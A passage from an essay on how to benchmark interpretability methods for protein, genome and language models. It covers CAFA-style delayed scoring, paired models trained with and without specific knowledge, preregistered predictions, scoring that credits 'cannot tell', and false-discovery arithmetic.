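Sealing the claims doesn't remove bias in which proteins get tested. Biologists study proteins linked to disease more than others, so a claim about a feature specific to an obscure family of bacteria could go untested for decades. Organisers can reduce this problem by arranging experiments themselves. The third round of CAFA included such experiments, described in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations for hundreds of genes through experimental screens*.

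Delayed scoring can also leak answers when a finding was published before the database was frozen but curators entered it afterwards, because a labelling model could have read the paper. In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) therefore also checked performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations.

CAFA is still active. *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation* (Friedberg, 2025) announced a new round with $50,000 in prizes. Phan and colleagues have also built a server that repeats the evaluation whenever a new database version appears, roughly every eight weeks, and its first test set has 7,401 proteins. Both projects score predictions of protein function, and no round appears to have scored explanations of a model. The server would be a practical place to start scoring them.

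### Remove the knowledge from one of two models

Researchers could train pairs of models in the same way, except that one model in each pair never sees the data that teaches a particular piece of knowledge. An investigator uses the method being tested on one model at a time, without being told which kind it is, and reports whether the knowledge is present. The method's score is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If the investigator reports the knowledge in 18 of 20 models that have it and 14 of 20 that lack it, the method scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Giving the same answer for every model scores zero.

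The subtraction matters because a method can miss knowledge a model has, as well as report knowledge it lacks. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that a linear probe found no sign of memorisation in a model that had demonstrably memorised a set of test questions, each inserted 50 times into its training data.

The control would be a third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated data removed instead. If a method indicates that this model also lacks the knowledge, it is detecting the smaller dataset.

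It is hard to train a model that lacks specific knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) used pairs of models to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. One model in each pair was trained on the full data, and the other on data without the texts that supported a set of facts. Removing those texts lowered accuracy on the facts by less than four percentage points. In one pair, the full model knew only 52 facts that the filtered model did not, and in a pair trained on Wikipedia, only 261. The researchers used only those facts in their later tests, and a benchmark should do the same.

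A filter can also miss documents, and *DETER* (2026), which tries to keep medical knowledge out of language models, notes that any medical text missed this way remains available for ordinary training. Larger gaps between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data are still possible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the filtered model did significantly worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, even after both had practised the question format.

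To remove the motif TGACTCA from the training genomes, researchers would also have to delete TGAGTCA, which is the same site read from the opposite strand. But random DNA would contain TGACTCA about once in every 4⁷ = 16,384 letters, so a good model would learn to predict its absence. The model would then know something about TGACTCA, and an SAE might have a feature for it. Moving the copies to random places would be better, because the motif would keep its usual frequency but its position would no longer carry any information about genes.

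Paired language models exist, but there appears to be no set of paired protein or genome models for scoring interpretability methods. This is probably partly because each concept needs its own training run, which is expensive.

### Commit to predictions before the experiment

Researchers can make an explanation fit almost any result if they write it after seeing the result. They could instead publish their predictions, with a pass mark for each, before they change anything in the model.

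*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models get plus and minus signs wrong in mathematics, recorded six predictions and their pass marks for each model in a version-control system before computing any result on the held-out data. It reported every outcome, including the failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on why models keep some rules during training and lose others, also registered in advance which results would count as refutations. Seven of these applied, and two occurred.

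A benchmark should favour predictions on which rival explanations disagree. For example, researchers might claim that a DNA model predicts high gene activity because it detects the motif TGACTCA. They could register in advance that changing the motif to TCACTCA will lower the predicted activity in at least 80 of 100 new sequences, and that replacing a G with a C elsewhere will do so in fewer than 20. Neither change alters the combined share of G and C, so someone who thinks the model responds only to that share would expect the predicted activity to stay the same in both cases. In the permutation networks, several interventions had the same effect whether or not the network could use cosets, so correct predictions of those effects would have earned credit without showing whether it could.

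The control is an investigator who predicts the effects of the same interventions without seeing the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows why this control is necessary. It tested explanations of language models by changing one factor in a prompt and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Tools that read the activations gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone, including on a set of 4,433 claims about one model.

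Researchers could still score well by registering safe predictions, so the organisers should choose the interventions. A good score would support only the claim about the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses a standard ranking of causal claims to identify those that go beyond their evidence. A claim about cells based only on changes to a model would be an example. Supporting the claim about cells would require separate registered predictions about cells, scored against measurements such as the CRISPRi data.

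Individual studies have thus shown that registration is practical. A shared benchmark, with the same interventions for every method, still seems to be missing.

### Give credit for "cannot tell"

Most scores treat an honest "cannot tell" as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. A benchmark could instead give 1 point for a correct claim, 0 for "cannot tell" and −k for a wrong claim. An investigator who is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from making a claim, so claiming is worthwhile only if

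p > k / (1 + k).

If a right claim scores 1 point, a wrong claim loses k = 4 points and declining scores 0, making a claim raises the expected score only when the claim is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Suppose one method makes 100 claims and gets 70 right, while another makes 50 claims, gets 45 right and declines the other 50. The first scores 70 − 4 × 30 = −50, and the second scores 45 − 4 × 5 = 25.

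The data must include questions that nobody could answer from the evidence provided. For example, organisers could supply sequences in which two motifs always occur together and ask which one activates a feature. As a control, they would ask again with sequences that contain one motif without the other. A good method should decline to answer the first time and answer the second.

Studies often exclude such cases. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a system that can decline to give a reason for a case, but the test data excluded every case with no determinable reason. The paper therefore makes no quantitative claim about the value of declining. *Excess Separability* handles the problem better, treating two statistically significant results as uninterpretable. The texts that the model had probably seen were older than the others, so the probe might have detected their age rather than whether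 the model had seen them.

One weakness is that a method can avoid negative scores by making no claims. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting a language model's accuracy alongside how often it declines to answer, because 85 per cent accuracy means something different if the model declined 5 per cent of the questions or 40 per cent. CAFA's second round similarly scored methods in two modes, one of which penalised them for skipping proteins. The choice of k is also partly arbitrary, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge of the pass marks in their own framework for evaluating interpretability.

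*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether language models decline unanswerable questions. No equivalent benchmark appears to exist for explanations of models. One would be harder to build, because whether a question has an answer can depend on what the model knows, which is often what the investigators are trying to find out.

### How many claimed discoveries would be real

Even a good test can produce mostly false discoveries if real ones are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 20 of 1,000 unnamed features represent something real and new. A test passes 80 per cent of the real ones and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest:

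- Real features that pass: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- Other features that pass: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Of the 65 features that pass, 16 are real, or about one in four.

Suppose researchers apply a second test to those 65 claims, with the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes. It passes 0.80 × 16 = 12.8 real features and 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 others, so about 84 per cent of the remaining claims are right. Together, the two tests miss about 7 of the 20 real features.

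The result depends heavily on how common real discoveries are:

| Real discoveries among 1,000 features | Claims that are right after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 84% |
| 100 | 64% | 97% |
| 500 | 94% | 99.6% |

A test can look excellent on a benchmark where half the features are real, even if three-quarters of its claims would be wrong in a domain where only 2 per cent are. Because nobody knows the true share of real features in an unfamiliar domain, benchmarks should report false-positive and false-negative rates separately, so that researchers can recalculate the result for any share they consider plausible.

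Some statistical methods limit the share of false discoveries directly. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares SAE features with artificial decoys called knockoffs and selects 129 features, with a limit of 10 per cent on the share expected to be false. This limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so the false share in any one list can be higher. The method also needs labelled data for a specific task, so "real" here means related to those labels.

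Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If half of the 49 false features pass the second test because they share a flaw that neither test detects, 24.5 false claims remain along with 12.8 true ones, so only about a third are right. Two tests that use the same SAE, or the same sequencing data, are likely to miss the same flaws. A registered intervention on the model and a later database entry are a better pair because they check different things. A feature for a sequencing adapter could pass every intervention, since the model does use it, but biologists are very unlikely to record the adapter as a binding site.
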